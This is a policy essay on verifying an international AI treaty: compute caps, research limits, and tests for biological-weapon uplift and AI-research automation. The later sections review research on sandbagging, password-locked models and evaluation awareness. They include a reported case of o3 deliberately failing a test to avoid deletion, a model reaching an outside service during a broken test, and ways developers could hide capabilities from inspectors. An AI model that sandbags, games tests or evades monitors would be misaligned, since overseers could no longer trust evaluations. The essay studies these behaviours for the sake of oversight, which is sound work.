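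Verification also gets harder on this timetable. After three years, the number of H100s needed to secretly break the cap within a year would have fallen from 80 to three. It would soon be impossible to verify that states were obeying the cap, even though anyone can check that the number in the treaty has changed.

A technical body could revise the cap in response to evidence. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto. The body could get some of the evidence it needs by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether they were improving.

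Thirty days is probably too short to be sure that algorithmic progress has sped up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues needed two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress, and their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. A government that benefits from a loose cap could reasonably call the evidence inconclusive and let the emergency change expire.

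Drafters could instead keep an emergency cut in force until both governments vote to lift it. This would protect the cap from deadlock. But it would let one official restrict an entire industry on weak evidence, and either government could then prolong the restriction to hurt the other's companies. Some states might refuse to sign a treaty with that rule.

### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting cap also requires limits on research, though they call such limits controversial and normally a bad idea. Their draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training methods that operate across scattered sites and on the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. Officials would classify restricted work as controlled,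 meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited, meaning nobody may fund, teach or publish it.

Barnett agrees that governments would need some restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. If the restrictions worked, g would stay close to 1. The parties could then use scaling laws to set the cap, because algorithms and data would have stopped changing.

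Inspectors could check compliance with the research ban fairly well in runs above 10^22 FLOP, which they must approve. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence of illegal research. Inspectors would have no right to examine smaller runs, so a researcher could test a new way of filtering data on small models without their knowing.

For that kind of work, the treaty relies on tracking people through interviews, employment records and auditors placed in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries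 that refuse to cooperate, and that a state which keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of secret research programmes.

One precedent for restricting research is American law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A gentler example is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Either approach would be harder with AI, because so much of the knowledge is already public and so many companies use it. Restrictions would also deprive society of the useful products that the banned research would have led to, and give governments a reason to watch scientists who have done nothing wrong.

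All of these checks assume that people do the research. A state that already has a model capable of doing it needs only chips to run that model, which is legal under the MIRI draft. Barnett therefore argues that a treaty should prevent anyone from training a model that can substantially automate AI research, and that if one already exists, inspectors must monitor what it is used for. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research to matter. Anyone drafting a treaty now would have to test whether that is still true, because it can't be determined from the number of operations used to train a model.

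## Defining a prohibited capability and testing for it

A rule against models that can automate AI research, or help someone make a pathogen, needs a test that inspectors from rival governments would score the same way. The drafter has to name a harm, describe the ability that would enable it, choose tasks that represent that ability, specify how hard testers must try to elicit it, set a threshold score, and say what happens to a model that reaches that score. A model that gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon is a good example to work through, because most lists of AI dangers include it and researchers have tested for it in several ways.

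### From a harm to a definition

The harm to prevent is that someone releases a pathogen that kills a great many people, which they could not have done alone. The ability that a model would need to enable this is harder to describe, but Anthropic's wording is a fair first draft. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe.

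Two governments could sign that sentence and then disagree about whether any given model violates it. It sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" and doesn't specify what the help is compared with. A novice already has search engines, textbooks, videos and older AI models, and developers choose different baselines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, examines whether Beam helps a novice more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, does. In another approach, which the Frontier Model Forum describes and Meta adopted in 2025, developers ask whether a model could uniquely enable a particular attack scenario.

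A company deciding whether a release makes things worse can reasonably compare each model with the last one, but in a treaty this comparison would let the limit drift. If every new model helped novices 20% more than its predecessor, a small trial would fail to detect the difference each time, and after ten models the help would have grown sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). A treaty needs a fixed baseline, such as what novices can do with the internet but without AI.

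A tighter draft might prohibit a model if novices using it complete an agreed set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as similar novices who have only the internet. Inspectors can test this by counting the tasks each group completes. However, the definition doesn't cover help to experts or help with obtaining or releasing a pathogen, and the threshold of "twice" is a political choice about how much extra danger the parties will accept.

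### Tasks that stand for the ability

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids making biological weapons, so testers cannot directly check whether an AI system could help someone make one. They have to use harmless tasks that require similar knowledge or skill.

**Question sets** are the cheapest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Testers can repeat such a test on every new model within hours. A high score shows that a model can answer the questions, but a novice using it may not know what to ask, or may understand the answer and still fail at the laboratory work.

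**Agent tasks** give the model a computer and tools and let it do the job itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a suite of over a hundred such tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agent tasks suit a ban on models that can carry out cyberattacks or AI research, because nearly all of that work happens on a computer. For the novice, they cover only the part of the job that involves no physical work.

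**Controlled trials** come closest to measuring the harm itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public one. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

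Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the model group got that far. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

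The question-set results alone would have led readers to expect a bigger difference than the trial showed. That gap is the best argument for requiring trials with people, although the models in this trial are now well over a year old. When results arrive six months after the experiment, as these did, developers have already replaced the models tested.

Trials that only test planning are quicker. Reflection gave ten people access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3, asked each to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and scored the plans against 14 things a workable protocol should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection treats the results as one piece of evidence among several. Twenty people is a small sample, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) mentions earlier studies with only 8 to 10 participants.

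The same method works for other abilities. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A trial like this could test whether a model breaks a rule against models that greatly accelerate AI research, and it takes days rather than months.

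### How hard to try

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and it can change the result as much as the choice of task does. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. With the filters on, the study would have measured the filters instead of the model's ability, and a government or thief holding the model's parameters could remove them. The researchers also gave every participant four hours of training in using models.

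Even so, the participants may not have used the models' full capabilities. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day and struggled to get accurate answers on the DNA assembly task. Novices in 2027 will have had more practice using models. The treaty therefore has to describe the user as well as the model, including how much training the user gets and whether an expert may write the prompts.

A treaty could copy METR's procedure for testing models on agent tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers first try a new model on a small practice set. They use this set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work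 with and whether any of its successes came from cheating. Using two sets stops testers from tuning their methods to the tasks that determine the result. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

A treaty annex would have to specify which tools are allowed, how many attempts are made, how long each lasts, and how many hours of expert effort are required. It would also have to state whether testers may fine-tune the model. Testers should be allowed to do so if the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, because anyone could then fine-tune it. For a model that stays in a well-guarded data centre, the parties might reasonably accept less thorough testing.

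### What a failed attempt proves

Suppose a model fails at every attempt. If its true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
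|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column matters when a user can try many times and recognise success. A hacker can, because it's clear whether a break-in worked. The middle column is the better guide for a novice with 100 different plans for making a virus, who can't tell which one is right without weeks in a laboratory.

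The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. METR reports that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always passes or always fails a given task, six attempts at each of five tasks provide only as much information as five independent attempts. The formula's upper bound on the true success rate after 30 failures is then 45%. A treaty should therefore measure sample size by the number of tasks, and require many of them.

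This problem is worse in trials with people, because participants are expensive. Hong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of the two completion rates could lie between 0.24 and 2.62. Their result is therefore consistent with models hindering novices, but also with models more than doubling a novice's chances, which the draft rule above would prohibit.

Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. If models made no difference and 6.6% of people completed the work, inspectors would need about 365 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling, and about 1,070 to exclude a 50% increase. Growing cells is a more practical test. Over half the participants manage it without a model, so about 60 people in each group would be enough to exclude a 50% increase. The drafter therefore has to choose between a task close to the harm and one that a trial of reasonable size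 can measure.

Governments also need to agree in advance on who counts as a participant. When Hong and colleagues included everyone, the difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant (P = 0.025). Because they had registered their analysis beforehand, readers can trust that they didn't pick the result they preferred. Without a rule agreed in advance, two rival governments would each pick the result that suited them.

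These calculations don't account for better elicitation methods. Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a design task when testers simply ask it for the answer. Its success rate with that method is probably below 3%. If another team then gives the model the right software and it succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, the first estimate was correct for its method but no help in judging what the model could do with better tools. Another 1,000 attempts with the original method would have made that estimate more precise without revealing the ability. The statistics apply only to the method tested, and testers can't sample from methods that don't exist yet.

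One verified success is much stronger evidence that a model has a prohibited capability than many failures are that it lacks it. A negative result should have an expiry date, and inspectors should repeat the test when someone publishes a better scaffold or fine-tuning method. A negative result is also reliable only if the model did its best on the test, which the developer or the model itself may have reason to prevent.

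### The mark and what follows

When the evidence is this uncertain, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than where the threshold is set. Hong and colleagues' results neither establish nor rule out that models from mid-2025 at least double a novice's chances, so all of those models would be legal if inspectors had to prove the doubling and prohibited if developers had to disprove it.

The second rule is more cautious, but on the core tasks it would require a trial of about 730 people for every new model. Drafters could reduce this burden by testing in stages. Question sets would first clear models with very little knowledge of biology. The rest would go through a planning trial, and only models that did well there would need a laboratory trial on tasks that many people can complete. The first stage would spare the many smaller models from further testing, but not frontier models,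 which already outscore experts on the virology questions.

The parties must also decide what happens to a model that reaches the threshold. Company thresholds generally trigger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at its chemical and biological thresholds Anthropic commits to filters, access controls and security for the model. The notes on Mythos Preview record that the model had probably crossed one of these thresholds, CB-1, but Anthropic still released it to selected organisations.

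A treaty could do the same and allow such models behind agreed safeguards, but inspectors would then have to check the safeguards too. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Webull, an investment site, adds that the company found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. If the treaty bans the model outright, it has to specify whether the developer must stop training, hand over the parameters or delete them, and what happens to checkpoints saved during training.

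### Time horizons and composite scores

Some measures try to capture general ability instead of one dangerous skill. They provide little evidence about whether a model could help a novice work with pathogens, but they are the main evidence about whether a model could automate AI research.

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR pays experts to do each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which in simplified form is

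chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. A treaty that says only "a 12-hour horizon" has thus left open a fourfold difference.

The time horizon figure, which has doubled about every three or four months since 2024, is intuitive but a shaky basis for a prohibition. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its task suite was unreliable above 16 hours because too few tasks were that long.

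The human completion times also introduce error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the experts' failed attempts as well as their successes raises horizons by 28% to 47%. That would raise a 12-hour estimate to between 15 and 18 hours, so whether a model exceeds a 16-hour limit could depend on how inspectors treat failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it does depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied annual growth from tenfold to seventeenfold.

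Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If drafters set thresholds at one hour, ten hours and 100 hours, models won't necessarily cross them at even intervals.

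A composite score combines many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the approach of Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty))).

The ECI uses one formula for every test, so it can place models that never took the same tests on a single scale, and that scale can continue after any one test becomes too easy. This makes it good for tracking the pace of progress but a poor basis for banning a particular ability, since the overall score can be low for a dangerous biology model and high for a model that excels at mathematics but is harmless in a laboratory.

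Converting one general measure into another is also risky. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons that people had extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs and AI agents do worse on messy work, but a gap this large means a treaty cannot treat the two figures as interchangeable.

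### AI research ability in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite, and that progress on some abilities is still exponential.

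The models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results more than borderline useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning is easy to use where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but hard to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

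Measurement gets harder partly because it relies on skilled people. If three experts each attempt a 200-hour task, calibrating it takes 600 hours of skilled work, and calibrating 100 such tasks would take about 30 working years. By then, newer models would have replaced the ones being tested. Judgement tasks have no answer key, so their scores depend on who grades them.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two versions, one of which is based on the pace of progress instead of on tasks. Zinner (2026) sets out the definition of this version in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace, with two years' progress in one, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. The other version requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. The company says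 its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing this.

That is an unusually precise threshold, but informed people still could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed a speed-up of less than two. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards "not yet". A day later, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, since progress on an internal version of the ECI had roughly doubled over the past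 year. On November 9, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

These statements are consistent, because they concern different dates and models and one is a forecast, but any one of them could decide whether a project was legal under a treaty. The public cannot settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic and Washington would be least willing to show that evidence to a rival government, which would want it most.

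Evidence can also be too weak to show that a model lacks a prohibited capability. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but considered the report's own evidence inadequate to show it. Later testing and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field persuaded METR. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart, so the tests could no longer rule the ability out.

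### Why company thresholds transfer poorly

A treaty could borrow a company's thresholds, which would save years of drafting. But each company writes its own thresholds, chooses its own tests, judges the results and may change any of these. Companies also disagree about what a model's help should be compared with, as the examples of Anthropic, Reflection and Meta show. The same model could therefore reach one company's threshold and fall below another's.

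The definitions also change quickly. Anthropic lists nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Five of them date from February 2026 or later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons.

Rewording a threshold can change what it covers, as the threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, shows. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now describes a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, while the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it a narrowing because it leaves out other ways a model could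 help. The blogger seems to be right about the text, since a model might make a capable team much faster without replacing its best scientist. In the August report, Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models had reached the new standard.

Such a change need not be made in bad faith. A company that learns more about a danger should improve its definition, and Anthropic publishes its changes where critics can find them. Between states, however, the same change would amend the treaty. If a government redefined a prohibited weapon while its own laboratory was close to building one, other governments would not assume good faith.

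### The case for shared definitions

Still, the companies' disagreements are mostly about conventions, which negotiators can settle. The Frontier Model Forum says capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in company safety frameworks. The Seoul declaration of 2024 and the scientists' red lines from Beijing both cover AI help with weapons of mass destruction, so the parties would at least start by agreeing on one harm to prevent.

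Much of a shared test already exists for whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Hong and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance, used harmless tasks and had assessors judge the results blind. American and Chinese laboratories could each run that protocol with their own volunteers on the same model, through an interface that doesn't reveal its parameters, and compare the results. Neither government gains if amateurs anywhere can make a pathogen, which removes one common reason for disputing definitions.

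Companies may also want common rules. Anthropic's policy recommends industry-wide measures that are stricter than its own commitments, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A definition that also bound its competitors would remove part of the objection to acting alone.

Agreement on AI research would be much harder to reach because the dangerous ability is also the one each side most wants. Measuring that ability by the pace of progress requires a company's most secret data. A controlled trial like METR's pilot would reveal fewer secrets because it needs only a model, a task and a group of researchers, so it is a better starting point for a treaty than Anthropic's definition.

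Tests will become outdated under any definition, so the treaty text should fix the ability, the baseline and the threshold, and leave the tasks to an annex that a technical body can revise. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the body would run several older models on both the old and new tasks. If those models score higher on the new tasks, it would raise the pass mark accordingly, so that a model doesn't become illegal only because the tasks changed.

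## Gamed tests and hidden capabilities

AI developers normally want their models to score well, because high scores attract customers and investors. A capability limit reverses that incentive, since a high score could make a model illegal and waste the money spent on training it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) compares a laboratory that hides its model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

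Models can also cheat to get higher scores, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a monitor to catch those that do. When the institute once misconfigured a cyber test so that it was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model can get a misleadingly low score because its developer didn't test it thoroughly or trained it to fail, or because the model underperformed of its own accord. The score doesn't show which, so a government that trained its model to fail could blame the model or claim that its testers ran out of time.

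### Weak testing

The easiest way to get a low score is to test the model badly, by giving it too few attempts or withholding the tools it needs. This doesn't require tampering with the model, and the result looks the same as an honest mistake by the testers.

Scher and Thiergart think that results reported by developers provide very little confidence on their own. They add that outside testing currently relies almost entirely on trusting developers not to cheat. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that independent testers, including METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and access to test frontier models rigorously. These problems exist even though companies and testers mostly cooperate, so they would probably be worse between rival states.

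A party could also submit the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so a cheating party would have an innocent explanation for any difference. They propose using secure hardware to detect substitutions by comparing codes calculated from the model's parameters during training, testing and use. They expected this to take one to four years, and were unsure whether existing chips are secure enough.

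Inspectors can retest a model that is in public use. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models and found that 40 questions were enough to tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs. Retesting would expose a party that submitted one model for testing and sold another. It would not help with a model that the party keeps for its own laboratories or army.

### Training a model to fail

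In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to hide their abilities in areas such as coding and mathematics, then tried to recover those abilities by further training. Training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks that required a long answer, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in detecting models that hide their abilities. A team of three or four people at UK AISI prepared five models. Three were honest, and two sandbagged, meaning they scored at least 10 percentage points below their real ability on at least one test. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging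 all three honest models and missing one sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Training on one correct example from a test was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which nobody had trained to fail, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The original tests had understated what those honest models could do, which shows that weak testing can hide capabilities even without sandbagging.

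A treaty can avoid part of this difficulty by applying the limit to the highest verified score, no matter who obtained it. Inspectors could then enforce the limit without proving that anyone had cheated, though they would still need proof to accuse a government of bad faith.

One of the sandbagging models hid its ability on only one hacking test, and training it on other tasks didn't reveal that ability. The other underperformed on many tests, and training on a single science example was enough to improve its hacking score. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one hidden ability often unlocked others. A state would probably hide only the prohibited ability, so treaty drafters should plan for models that underperform selectively.

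The auditing game provides limited evidence about states. It involved only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and both sandbagging models in the final round came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues say their method represents a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators, but a government could put far more than three or four people's time into doing so.

Inspectors who can examine a model's internal workings may do better. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used four techniques to make three models underperform, and restored the models' full ability in every case. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody had designed them to defeat the restoration method.

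### Models that recognise tests

A model that underperforms without being told to could mislead even an honest government. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test. According to a hidden note, high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

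*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested a similar incentive by telling a model that its developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5% on the subject. A treaty that required developers to remove prohibited abilities would create that incentive outside a test, and future models could learn about it from their training data.

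These were artificial situations. UK AISI searched the records of its past tests, which covered many models and tasks, and found no evidence of sandbagging, though it found some models that recognised they were being tested. However, it looked only for overt signs, and the auditing game showed that sandbagging can leave no such signs in a transcript.

Models are getting better at recognising tests but say so less often. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), UK AISI asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. O'Brien gives much higher recognition rates, 80% and 72%, perhaps from a different measure, but reports the same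 fall in unprompted mentions.

Chinese models also recognise tests, which matters for a treaty between Washington and Beijing. They went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The finding comes from Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

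Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model trying to look safe would do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

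A small experiment suggests that newer models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the results very tentative. They may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the added sentence hinted at what the test was for.

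Developers do not yet publish the information about evaluation awareness that a treaty would require. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three recent models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a test score for the effect of evaluation awareness.

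### What the countermeasures can establish

**Further training before the test** can show that a model has an ability it appeared to lack. It is the best method available for tasks with clear answers, but prohibited abilities are often harder to test this way. A correct training example of how to make a pathogen would itself be dangerous, and if the model is better than any human expert, nobody can write a good enough example. Inspectors who can recognise a good answer could use reinforcement learning instead, but only if the model sometimes gives one that they can reinforce.

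Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well when it suspects it is being trained and keep sandbagging otherwise. A more basic problem is that inspectors need a copy of the model that they can change, and a state may refuse to provide one. A treaty would have to treat refusal as a failed test, or this countermeasure would be voluntary.

**Having inspectors do the elicitation themselves** solves the problem of a developer that doesn't try hard enough. It also gives the inspectors' governments a reason to send their best people, who might learn how a rival's model works. Scher and Thiergart suggest running these tests in a highly secure data centre that both sides trust. They conclude that, for sufficiently advanced AI, it may be impossible to prove that testers tried hard enough to rule out sandbagging.

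**Secret test questions** stop a developer from training a model to fail those particular questions. But the treaty names the ability inspectors are looking for, so a developer could still train a model to do badly on, say, virology in general without seeing any questions. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can also record the questions the first time inspectors use them. To prevent this, inspectors would need new questions for every test or hardware that keeps the developer from seeing them.

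New questions may still look like a test to a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. Mixing test questions with real users' requests might make the test questions harder to recognise, but a rival state would have to let inspectors into its live service.

**Comparing a model's score with a prediction** can reveal a discrepancy that needs explaining. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested two statistical checks on models that researchers had told to underperform, or "sandbag". One compares a model's answers to 40 questions with its past performance. The other looks for unusual patterns, such as missing easy questions while answering hard ones correctly. Together, the checks caught 94% to 97% of the sandbagging runs.

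The comparison with past performance works mainly when a model underperforms on everything. In runs where models did this, the median shift would cut a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to about 16%. Selective underperformance cut that chance only to between 41% and 44%, so inspectors had to rely on the pattern check, which also flags about 10% of honest runs. If inspectors tested 100 models and two were sandbagging, they would probably catch both but would also accuse about ten honest developers.

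A new model has no past scores, so inspectors would have to predict its ability from its training compute or pretraining loss. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scored like one trained with 10^24, its developer would have to explain why. The explanation could be honest. For example, a developer that removed virology papers from the training data could have a strong general model that scores badly on virology, and a sensible treaty would encourage such filtering. The prediction also requires a compute or loss figure that inspectors can trust, so a capability limit would again depend on measuring something other than capability.

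**Staff interviews** can expose deliberate cheating, because someone has to give the order to test a model weakly or train it to fail, and a witness might describe it. But few people need to know. Three or four were enough to prepare the models in the auditing game, whereas hundreds are credited with building a frontier model. A state could choose a few people it trusts and threaten them with prison if they talk. Interviews are also of little use when a model underperforms without anyone instructing it to, because staff may sincerely believe it lacks the ability.

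Combining several of these methods makes cheating harder, especially for a developer that hasn't prepared for all of them, but it can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Inspectors also can't examine models they don't know about.

### What each kind of cheating leaves behind

Breaking a compute limit takes chips, buildings and electricity, so satellites and power records can reveal a large site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that governments can look for unusual hardware imports and payments, but says such methods are much less useful for violations that involve only software.

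Hiding an ability can be one of those. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the sandbaggers in the auditing game, on 10 million tokens would take

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP,

or about three hours of one H100's time at 40% utilisation. No satellite or power meter would pick that out from a data centre's ordinary work. The finished model can be a file of the same size as before. If the model underperforms of its own accord, there may not even be a training record to find.

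A hidden ability can leave traces once someone uses it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs, such as unexpected economic gains, that a country is using far more capable models than it has declared. They add that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. These are among the uses a rival government would worry about most.

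A defender of capability limits can reply that compute records depend on honesty too. Inspectors can see that a chip exists, but often have to rely on its owner's account of what it did. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips actually did 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The explanation may be true, but an inspector who accepts it is trusting the developer about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times MIRI's cap. Scher and Thiergart also think a state could disguise training from simple sensors if it accepted a speed loss of about 20%.

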